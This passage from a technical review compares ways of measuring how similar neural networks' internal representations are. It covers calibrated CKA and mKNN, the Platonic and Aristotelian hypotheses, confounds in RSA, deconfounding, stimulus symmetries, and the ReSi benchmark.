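| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes result comes from only 48 of the pairs, all involving the DINOv2 vision models, because calibrating this measure takes a lot of computation. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers changed the significance level from 5 per cent to 1 or 10 per cent, and when they replaced the ranking with a direct measure of how well each language model predicts text. They also compared language models with models trained on video, and again found a rising trend in mKNN but not in calibrated CKA.

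All 204 pairs of models were significantly more alike than chance under both CKA and mKNN. Calibration therefore left the evidence for some shared structure intact but weakened the evidence that this structure grows with ability. For linear CKA, the correlation with ability was still positive, at 0.45.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. The hypothesis is that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, though not necessarily on the distances. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because two representations with the same distances also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not follow. Gröger and colleagues therefore call their version a refinement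 rather than a refutation.

To test local distances separately, they used RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, which gives weight only to inputs that are extremely close. The raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about 0, and most were not significant. This is weak evidence that local distances disagree, because such a narrow kernel may leave little to compare, as in the two-cube experiment.

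### What a shuffled baseline can establish

The calibration's guarantee assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if the two models were unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as ten photographs of each of a hundred buildings, can violate this assumption. The researcher would then need a shuffle that keeps the groups intact.

Gröger and colleagues also warn that representational similarity has no known true scale. Their method can detect evidence of convergence beyond chance, but it cannot prove that convergence has or has not occurred. On its own, a calibrated score of 0.2 does not show how much two models have in common.

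A shuffled baseline also does not separate what networks learn from what untrained networks already share. In one simulation, Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA was zero. But when Tang and colleagues gave real questions to language models with random weights, the similarity scores were well above zero even after debiasing. Attributing a calibrated score to training therefore also requires untrained models as a control.

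*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Some of the reported alignment may reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as representations grow. On this view, agreement on local, task-relevant structure does not justify claims about how reality as a whole is organised, and the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what gives a representation its content. This philosophical objection would apply even if every similarity score were unbiased.

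### Neighbours and distances

Two replies from September and October 2026 dispute what the contrast between CKA and mKNN shows. Neither comes from the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis.

The September reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, points out that CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. First, CKA is global, using the whole dataset, while mKNN is local, using only near neighbours. Second, CKA depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN ignores how far away the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the first difference, but the second could be responsible.

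To separate the two, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. For network A in the four-picture example, the tree links the two cats, the two cars, and one cat to one car. The score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. For unrelated representations, it would average 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

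On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance. They first divided all distances in each representation by a typical large distance, so that overall scale did not matter. Every shared neighbour or link then counted according to the weight

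$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two representations and τ sets the tolerance (here it is not the calibration threshold). At a τ of 0.1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.39. At that setting, mKNN kept 39 per cent of its original calibrated score and tree overlap kept 35 per cent. At a τ of 0.01, they kept 5.8 and 5.5 per cent.

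Any stricter requirement lowers the scores, so the drop alone does not show much. The trend with model size also became flatter for both local and global structure, which is more informative. This supports Gröger and colleagues' claim that models converge on neighbours more than on distances, and it is better evidence than the narrow kernel provides. It also suggests that the distinction between local and global structure matters less than they supposed.

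However, the October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, questions whether the spanning tree is a global measure. When all distances differ, the tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 vision–language pairs, such links made up about 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1, which would explain the correlation of 0.968.

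The remaining links connect separate groups of neighbours and carry the global information. They matched more often than chance in 93 per cent of the pairs at middle layers and in all of them at the last layer. Vision and language models therefore seem to share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it is unsettled whether they share more of it as they grow. In the BLOOMZ family, the evidence that the overlap grows with model size was inconclusive, with a trend of 0.57 and a p-value of 0.23.

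The October study also tested one explanation for why models' distances differ. Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training objectives stretch distances differently but preserve their order. If so, a smooth increasing curve should convert one model's distances into another's. In the typical pair of models, such a curve explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a change of scale and a constant offset did. Most of the mismatch was scatter, so the models differ in which distances are longer as well as in how much longer they are.

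### Can calibration remove a real trend?

The more serious challenge in *From Plato to Aristotle* is to the calibration. When a researcher reports the highest score among many pairs of layers, the pair with the highest chance baseline tends to set the threshold, and that may not be the pair that produced the real score.

Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 and would score 0.10 by chance, while a second pair scores 0.45 and would score 0.40 by chance. The reported maximum of 0.50 comes from the first pair, but the shuffled maximum of about 0.40 comes from the second. Calibration gives (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would get 0.44. The procedure is still a valid test of whether the maximum beats chance. But if the highest baseline grows faster than the real score from one model to the next, the calibrated score can fall while the real score rises.

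The researchers compared four families of language models with the vision transformers from the re-analysis. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between the highest CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Size in billions of parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
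| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, shrank or reversed in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where each doubling of model size raised the raw score by 0.024 and the threshold by only 0.006. When the researchers used a fixed layer in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

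This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as proof that global structure stops converging, but it is not strong evidence that global structure does converge. The OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant, and width, depth and size all increased together. The researchers also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its upward trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, which removes the mismatch in the example above. The trend still reversed, to −0.88, so that mismatch can't be the whole explanation, at least for that family.

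Debiased CKA should help to settle the matter, because its baseline is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should change it very little. In the October study, calibration moved its trends by no more than 0.06, but in Gröger and colleagues' re-analysis, the correlation for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Width or depth can't easily explain such a large fall, because the threshold should be only a few thousandths with 1,024 inputs. The two studies measure trends differently, one within families and the other across all models, but calibration should have little effect on debiased CKA either way.

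### Dependence on dataset size and preprocessing

Neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but its value depends on the size of the dataset. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001 per cent of a million, where agreement requires much finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* discusses work by Koepke and colleagues (2026), who found that neighbour overlap (mKNN) between vision and language models falls sharply on larger datasets unless k, the number of neighbours, grows in proportion. They concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

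The October study measured the same effect on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. As the dataset grew from 256 images to 16,384, the median mKNN (k = 10) of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance baseline fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. When k grew in proportion to the dataset, the score stayed nearly constant. The drop at fixed k is therefore at least partly due to k covering a smaller share of the inputs, and mKNN scores from datasets of different sizes are comparable only if that share is the same.

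The trend in mKNN can also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. The original study clipped extreme values before scaling each activation vector to the same length. With that preparation, the October researchers found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the average shuffled score. When they scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it affects mKNN, the measure used to support both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses. Comparison with shuffled scores cannot reveal the problem because the real and shuffled scores use the same prepared activations.

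## Distance matrices that agree because of the chosen inputs

Shuffling the inputs can show that two distance matrices agree more than expected by chance, but not why they agree. Two networks can respond to different features of an image and still produce matching matrices, because those features occur together in the images the researcher chose. Conversely, networks that do the same job can produce different matrices.

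### Four images with linked features

Suppose one network has a single unit that measures how elongated an object is, and another has a single unit that measures how rough its surface is. Both scales are invented for this example.

| Image | Shape network (elongation) | Texture network (roughness) |
|---|---|---|
| Marble | 0 | 0 |
| Plum | 1 | 2 |
| Corn cob | 5 | 7 |
| Pine branch | 7 | 10 |

The six distances between images, starting with marble to plum and ending with corn cob to pine branch, are 1, 5, 7, 4, 6 and 2 in the shape network and 2, 7, 10, 5, 8 and 3 in the texture network. Both lists have the same rank order, so RSA with Spearman's correlation gives a perfect score of 1, although neither network encodes the other's feature.

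We can now replace the plum with a lychee, which is as round as the plum but as rough as the corn cob, and the corn cob with an aubergine, which is as long as the cob but as smooth as the plum. The shape network's distances stay the same, but the texture network's become 7, 2, 10, 5, 3 and 8. The correlation drops to −0.03, even though neither network has changed.

A permutation test on the first set would not have revealed the problem, because only one of the 24 ways to pair the images, the correct one, gives a correlation of 1. The agreement is real, but it comes from the link between shape and texture in the images.

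### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call such a link a second-order confound. An ordinary confound is a feature that tends to appear with a category, such as grass in photographs of cows. In a second-order confound, the distances between categories also match, so categories that are close in one feature are close in the other.

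Dujmović and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with two formulas in place of networks. Under one formula, two inputs are similar if they are close together. Under the other, they are similar if they lie in the same direction from the origin. When the inputs were invented clusters of "birds" and "bicycles", centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. When they were "dogs" and "aeroplanes", centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation was low. The centres are 9.9 apart in both sets, but those of the dogs and aeroplanes lie in the same direction, so only the first formula separates them. Dujmović and colleagues call a high score between different systems a mimic effect, and a score that changes with the test inputs a modulation effect.

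They then trained real networks to rely on different features. One copy of VGG-16, a standard image network, learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Other copies learned from the same photographs, each with one pixel altered at a position that indicated the class. In one condition, a search algorithm chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the ordinary network's distances between classes. In two control conditions, the correlation was near zero or negative.

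The ordinary network did not use the pixel. The pixel-trained networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing, so they had learned almost nothing else of use. Yet when the test images contained the pixel, RSA scores between networks from the first condition and the ordinary network were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. The control networks scored much lower. Without the pixel, all the pixel-trained networks had low scores.

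The same method worked on brain data. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a 5 × 5 pixel patch to each image, again at positions that matched the target distances, and trained networks from scratch to classify the patched images. These networks matched the monkeys' distance matrix as well as a network trained on natural images did. The monkeys had never seen the patch, so they and the networks could not have been using the same feature.

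These experiments show that a match is possible, but they needed a search algorithm to produce it. The last experiment did not use one. Its 92 test images, from a well-known comparison of human and monkey vision, belonged to six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand to follow the category hierarchy, with animate things closer to one another than to inanimate things, and faces closer to one another than to bodies. Over five such arrangements, the networks matched human IT cortex as well as networks trained on natural images did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored lower. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the study, gives p-values of 0.38 for the monkey comparison and 0.65 for the human one, so the pixel-trained and ordinary networks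 did not differ significantly, though this doesn't prove that their scores were equal.

The hierarchy matters because many natural features follow it. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a network that used only texture could produce roughly the same distance matrix as a brain that used shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable as well as possible. Their evidence better supports the claim that such mistakes are possible, since they acknowledge that they did not find a confound that explains any published score.

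### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

If the inputs cause the agreement, one remedy is to measure how similar the raw inputs are and remove that from both matrices. In 2022, Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed doing this by linear regression:

1. Compute a matrix K⁰ from the raw inputs, using inner products for CKA or Euclidean distances for RSA.
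2. For each network's matrix K, find the multiple α of K⁰ that fits it best.
3. Subtract that multiple from K.
4. For CKA only, set any negative eigenvalues of the result to zero and rescale it, because CKA needs a valid similarity matrix.
5. Compare the two corrected matrices as usual.

With ⟨ , ⟩ for multiplying two matrices cell by cell and adding up the products, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},\qquad K_{\text{corrected}}=K-\alpha K^0$$

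The corrected measures are still unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. Cui and colleagues tested them on several problems where they expected a particular answer.

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of two networks scrambled with random noise | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CKA of a network before and after fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Related pairs that score above random pairs, CKA | 24% | 50% |
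| Related pairs that score above random pairs, RSA | 2% | 25% |
| Correlation of CKA with similarity of image domains | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Correlation of CKA with similarity of languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
| Correlation of CKA with similarity in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The problem is clearest in the first two rows, where two scrambled networks looked more alike before the correction than a network and its own fine-tuned version. This comparison used the first layer, only 20 images and the usual estimate of HSIC, so bias from too few inputs may explain part of the 0.99.

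In the next two rows, each related pair has one network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and one trained on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues expected the early layers of both to detect similar simple features. The correction helped there, but no measure could pick out related pairs in the last four of the eight blocks of layers.

The language result comes from a model fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Fine-tuning on a more distant language should change the model more, but standard CKA ranked the languages in roughly the reverse order. This happened because each score was computed on a different language's sentences. Correcting for how similar the sentences were to one another mostly fixed the order. A rank correlation across four languages uses very few comparisons, though Cui and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times. The last row shows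 almost no gain.

The correction can also remove real signal. A network that passes its inputs through unchanged has a matrix equal to K⁰, so nothing remains to compare. The correction fails less obviously for the marble, plum, corn cob and pine branch. Suppose the raw images differ only in elongation and roughness, and the distance between two images combines both. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of these distances changes the RSA score from 1 to −1, because wherever the shape distance is larger than the input distance predicts, the texture distance is smaller, which gives the remainders exactly opposite rank orders. The remainders are at most 0.31 in size, against original distances of up to 10, so the score of −1 would be as misleading as the original score of 1.

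Cui and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for comparisons across datasets. Within one dataset, they expect it to lead to much the same conclusions as standard CKA. They also note that in some neuroscience studies, researchers should not remove the similarity of the inputs. The correction assumes that the inputs' contribution is additive, which is less plausible in deep layers.

The correction also removes only the effect of similarity between the raw inputs. VGG-16 received images of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, one telltale pixel barely affects the distance between two photographs, so the correction would probably leave most of the mimic effect in place.

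### Different matrices for the same function

A low score can be just as misleading if the inputs have a symmetry, which is a change to the inputs that leaves the set as a whole unchanged. For example, if a collection shows an object equally often at every angle, turning every picture by 30 degrees produces the same collection. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that such a symmetry allows many equally good representations with different similarity matrices.

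Their simplest network has four units that respond to a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and that unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions could be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or those angles plus an offset φ. The next layer can recover the input exactly at any offset if its weights change to match.

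Take four test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With no offset, each input activates one unit, so different inputs have an inner product of 0 and all distances are 1.41. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two units at 0.71. Neighbouring inputs now share a unit, which raises their inner product to 0.5 and reduces their distance to 1. For any offset φ from 0 to 90 degrees, an input's inner product is 1 with itself, 0 with the opposite input and ρ with each of its two neighbours, where

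$$\rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

The symmetry therefore fixes the pattern of the matrix, but ρ can still take any value from 0 to 0.5. Inputs on a sphere, with units in opposite pairs, leave three such numbers free, and inputs in ten dimensions leave 45. CKA between the representations with offsets of 0 and 45 degrees is 0.82. RSA is undefined because all six distances in the first matrix are equal, and a correlation requires them to vary.

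Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a shift of this kind preserves the similarity matrix for all inputs only if it rotates the activations. Some networks are designed to meet this condition, but ordinary networks usually don't, because they set negative values to zero and a different offset zeroes different units.

They also prove that any task that respects the symmetry can be done equally well at every offset. The result still holds with noise, as long as the noise depends on the input only through the units' responses. It fails if the task treats some angles specially. For example, a network that has to tell a 6 from a 9 cannot treat upside-down digits like upright ones.

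More units reduce the effect if they keep the same broad responses. For unit counts divisible by four, the normalised similarity of inputs 90 degrees apart varies over a range of

$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

where n is here the number of units. That is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But if each unit responds to a narrower range of angles, the variation returns. Training can also undo the benefit of extra units. In one simulation, 15 units gradually lined up along four directions. In others, a penalty on activity left only four of 15 units active.

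To test whether this happens with images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. They estimated each network's offset from its units' preferred angles. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference in offset grew, with a correlation of −0.91, while reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the offset (0.03). For three pretrained vision models, CKA also changed when the researchers shifted the starting angle of the rotated images. But those models probably don't treat all angles alike, so this doesn't show that the shifted representations serve the same function.

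Comparisons between networks trained from different seeds, and between recordings of one network or brain at different times, are most at risk. A falling score could mean only that the offset has drifted. Cui and colleagues' correction cannot remove this effect. If the raw similarities respect the symmetry, α is the same for every offset, so the method subtracts the same matrix from both networks' similarity matrices and leaves their difference unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not consider this sensitivity a flaw in every case, since a researcher may want to know whether each input activates one unit or several.

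### Which similarities carry over to other datasets?

Testing the same networks on other inputs shows how much a similarity score depends on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* did this for 64 vision models and 23 datasets, which included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical scans. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that model pairs with relatively similar representations on one dataset also have relatively similar representations on the other, even if the scores are all higher or lower on one of them.

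The scores themselves did not transfer well between datasets. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity were fairly stable, but those in the middle varied a lot. The relative similarities held up better, with an average correlation of 0.756 over all pairs of datasets and a standard deviation of 0.124. At that average correlation, one dataset's scores leave over 40 per cent of the variance in the other's unexplained.

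Consistency depended most on the training objective. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities. Models trained to match images with captions were the most similar to one another, but their similarity to supervised models, which learn from labelled images, was the least consistent. Architecture mattered little, and model size had a modest effect. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a model's representations to particular categories, so they generalize less well to images outside those categories.

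The training objective was partly confounded with dataset size and layer choice. Only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, and the researchers usually took self-supervised models' activations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the models' final task.

Agreement also depended on the dataset. Results from collections with many kinds of everyday objects agreed well with one another, while results from aircraft and medical images agreed with those from almost no other dataset. Sample size is unlikely to explain this, since linear CKA was already stable with 10,000 images.

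Similarities that persist across very different datasets are harder to attribute to one set of images. But if shape and texture are correlated in all the datasets, adding more such datasets won't separate their effects.

### Checks for generalising to new inputs

In brain studies, researchers often compare two models by testing whether one predicts the distance matrix better across subjects. This tests whether the result would hold for new subjects, but not for new images. Schütt's bootstrap therefore resamples both subjects and images. The same image can then appear twice, so the method leaves out any distance between an image and itself.

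Resampling subjects and images together overestimates the uncertainty. The true variance has three parts, from the choice of images, the choice of subjects and measurement noise, but the joint bootstrap counts the noise three times. Resampling only images or only subjects includes the noise once each time. Apart from small-sample factors, the right total is therefore

$$2\left(V_{\text{images}}+V_{\text{subjects}}\right)-V_{\text{both}}$$

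where each V is the variance from one of the three bootstraps. If the true contributions are 4 from images, 1 from subjects and 2 from noise, the bootstraps give 6, 3 and 11, and the formula recovers the correct total of 7. Without the correction, a researcher would miss some real differences between models.

Many models have weights that researchers fit to the brain data, and a flexible model can fit the particular images too closely. To guard against this, Schütt fits the weights on some images and subjects and tests them on held-out ones. This requires at least six images, because a test set of three yields only three distances. The method never uses distances between images in different test sets, so the result depends on how the images are divided. Averaging over several divisions helps.

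Neither check removes a confound that is present throughout the collection. In the plum and corn cob example, the score is 1 for every bootstrap sample where it is defined, because the distances always have the same order. New fruit would give the same result if roughness still followed elongation.

Only inputs that separate the features, as the lychee and aubergine did, can show whether two systems represent the same ones. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that do this, along with "controversial stimuli", images designed so that two models make different predictions about them. A researcher can also remove a suspected confound and check whether the similarity score stays high. In the pixel experiments, removing one pixel was enough to show that the match depended on the confound. It is harder to know what to remove from natural photographs, because they contain a vast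 number of features and combinations of features.

### The case for RSA

None of these critics wants to abandon RSA. Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, but they consider the method useful when the target matrix comes from a specific hypothesis. For example, a researcher who suspects that brightness explains a brain region's responses can build the distance matrix that brightness alone would produce and compare it with the data.

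Schütt defends distance matrices because they summarise what a population of neurons makes available to the rest of the brain. If the noise is equal in all directions, or the researcher first transforms the data to make it so, the full matrix captures the information available to any linear decoder, which reads out a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. The matrix leaves out which neuron carries which part of the information, so researchers don't need to match units. Dujmović and colleagues accept this advantage but point out that the matrix also leaves out which image features the neurons respond to.

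How much that omission matters depends partly on what a representation is. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces the dispute over this question to the 1990s, when the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that two minds represent a concept alike if it has the same position relative to their other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that identical geometries can have different meanings. One person might place a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog would occupy the same position in both minds, though the two people would think of it differently.

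On Churchland's view, two networks represent inputs alike if the distances between those inputs match, so the shape and texture networks represent the marble, plum, corn cob and pine branch alike. But he would still have to specify the inputs, because the two networks' distances no longer match when the lychee and the aubergine are included.

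## Whether similarity scores track what networks do

Researchers often compare representations to learn whether two networks work in the same way. Klabunde and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from their final classification layers. But networks with nearly the same outputs can also have very different representations, as Davari and colleagues' made-to-order heatmaps showed. A useful measure should respond only to differences that affect behaviour, and several groups have tested whether existing measures do.

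### Deleting components and changing seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity measures by their sensitivity and specificity, as is done for diagnostic tests. A sensitive measure responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour, and a specific one does not respond to changes that leave behaviour unaffected. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to patterns that matter more in the activations.

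The specificity test used pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in random seed. Such models behave much alike on familiar data, so layer 7 of one should be close to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA put these two layers further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did best, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 10 of a single network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five positions apart.

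The sensitivity test gave a different ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear probe on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the deletion as detected once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the distance between representations from two seeds. The probe was 80 per cent accurate with every component included, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

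| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the loss, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA did not detect the loss because strong components dominate the score, as they did in the block heatmaps. If one component has eigenvalue 100 and 99 others have eigenvalue 1, deleting all 99 lowers CKA only to 0.995. Procrustes distance uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are 10 and 1, so the small losses add up. Its angular version gives 45 degrees, half the maximum. CCA ignores the eigenvalues, so it is sensitive to the loss of weak components but also to the noise that a new seed puts into them.

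Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a rank correlation. They took the most accurate representation as a reference and measured every other representation's distance from it and difference in accuracy. A good measure should generally give larger distances to representations with larger differences in accuracy.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
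| BERT's seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's seed and number of components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
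| An image network's seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, though in the language tests it averaged only slightly higher than CKA (0.58 against 0.56). In the third row's test, models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed performed about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences in behaviour. All three measures partly detected these differences from familiar sentences alone.

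In the last three rows, no measure was very useful. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between those models, and they offer these cases as a challenge for future measures.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures. The benchmark covers 14 neural network architectures and seven datasets across images, language and graphs. The graph task is to classify nodes, such as papers in a linked set. The benchmark's six tests define the right answer in two ways.

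Two of the tests use the networks' outputs. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and scored every pair with each similarity measure. The first test correlates these scores with the difference in the two models' accuracy. The second uses differences in their predictions for individual inputs, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

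The other four tests build known differences into the networks:

- **Random labels.** Some groups of models learn the true labels, and others learn labels that are partly or wholly random.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an artificial clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups than for others.
- **Augmentation.** The groups see different amounts of altered training data.
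- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers that are close together should score as more similar than layers that are far apart.

In the first three, models from the same group should score as more similar than models from different groups. The table gives results for four measures, using one model and one dataset per domain, in the order graph, language, image. Jaccard similarity measures neighbour overlap and is closely related to mKNN.

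| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, −0.14, 0.21 | 0.32, −0.23, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.43, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 |
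| Augmentation | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.76, 0.52, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three rows score how well a measure separates same-group pairs of models from all other pairs, with 1 being perfect. Guessing would score about 0.44 with two groups of five models and 0.17 with five such groups, so some of the lower scores may be no better than chance.

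No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first overall for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

Differences in accuracy were especially hard to detect. In the three examples, the highest correlation for any of the 24 measures was 0.42, compared with 0.63 for differences in predictions. A similarity score from the last hidden layer is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks from different seeds will perform equally well.

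The shortcut results don't necessarily contradict those of Dujmović and colleagues, who found that RSA gave misleading scores for networks trained on images with a telltale pixel. That pixel lined up with the classes, whereas the shortcuts in the ReSi test set are random.

Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On the graph example, one correlated with differences in predictions at 0.63 and the other at −0.18. On the language example, the version that keeps the original size worked much better for identifying models trained on random labels (0.86 against 0.49). Activation size seems to carry information about some differences and obscure others.

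Based on these results, Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour-based measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language, and Jaccard similarity for images. The overall rankings depend on which six tests they chose, so a researcher with a specific question would do better to look at the results of the test closest to it. All the tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer.

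The tests with built-in differences also assume that networks in the same group are similar internally. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved as intended, but networks that behave identically can still differ internally. A measure that correctly separated two such networks would get a lower score.

### The same function with different representations

Input symmetries are one reason why networks can do the same task with different similarity matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that networks have this freedom even without symmetries. They studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to describe every solution exactly. Such a network turns an input x into the output

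$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

where $W_1x$ is the hidden representation. Any invertible linear map of that representation leaves the output unchanged if $W_2$ compensates for it.

In the four-picture example, suppose each network receives two inputs, one for kind (1 for a cat, −1 for a car) and one for colour (1 for black, −1 for white), and has to reproduce both. Network A doubles the first input in its hidden layer and halves it again at the output. Network B does the same to the second input. Both networks reproduce every input correctly, yet the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.47.

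A network can also carry information that its task does not need, as long as the output layer cancels or ignores it. With enough hidden units, the network can therefore arrange its representations of the inputs in almost any way. Braun and colleagues built a network that arranged items from a semantic hierarchy in the shape of an elephant and still classified every item correctly.

Whether noise removes this freedom depends on where it enters. Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so if it has variance σ², it adds an expected error of

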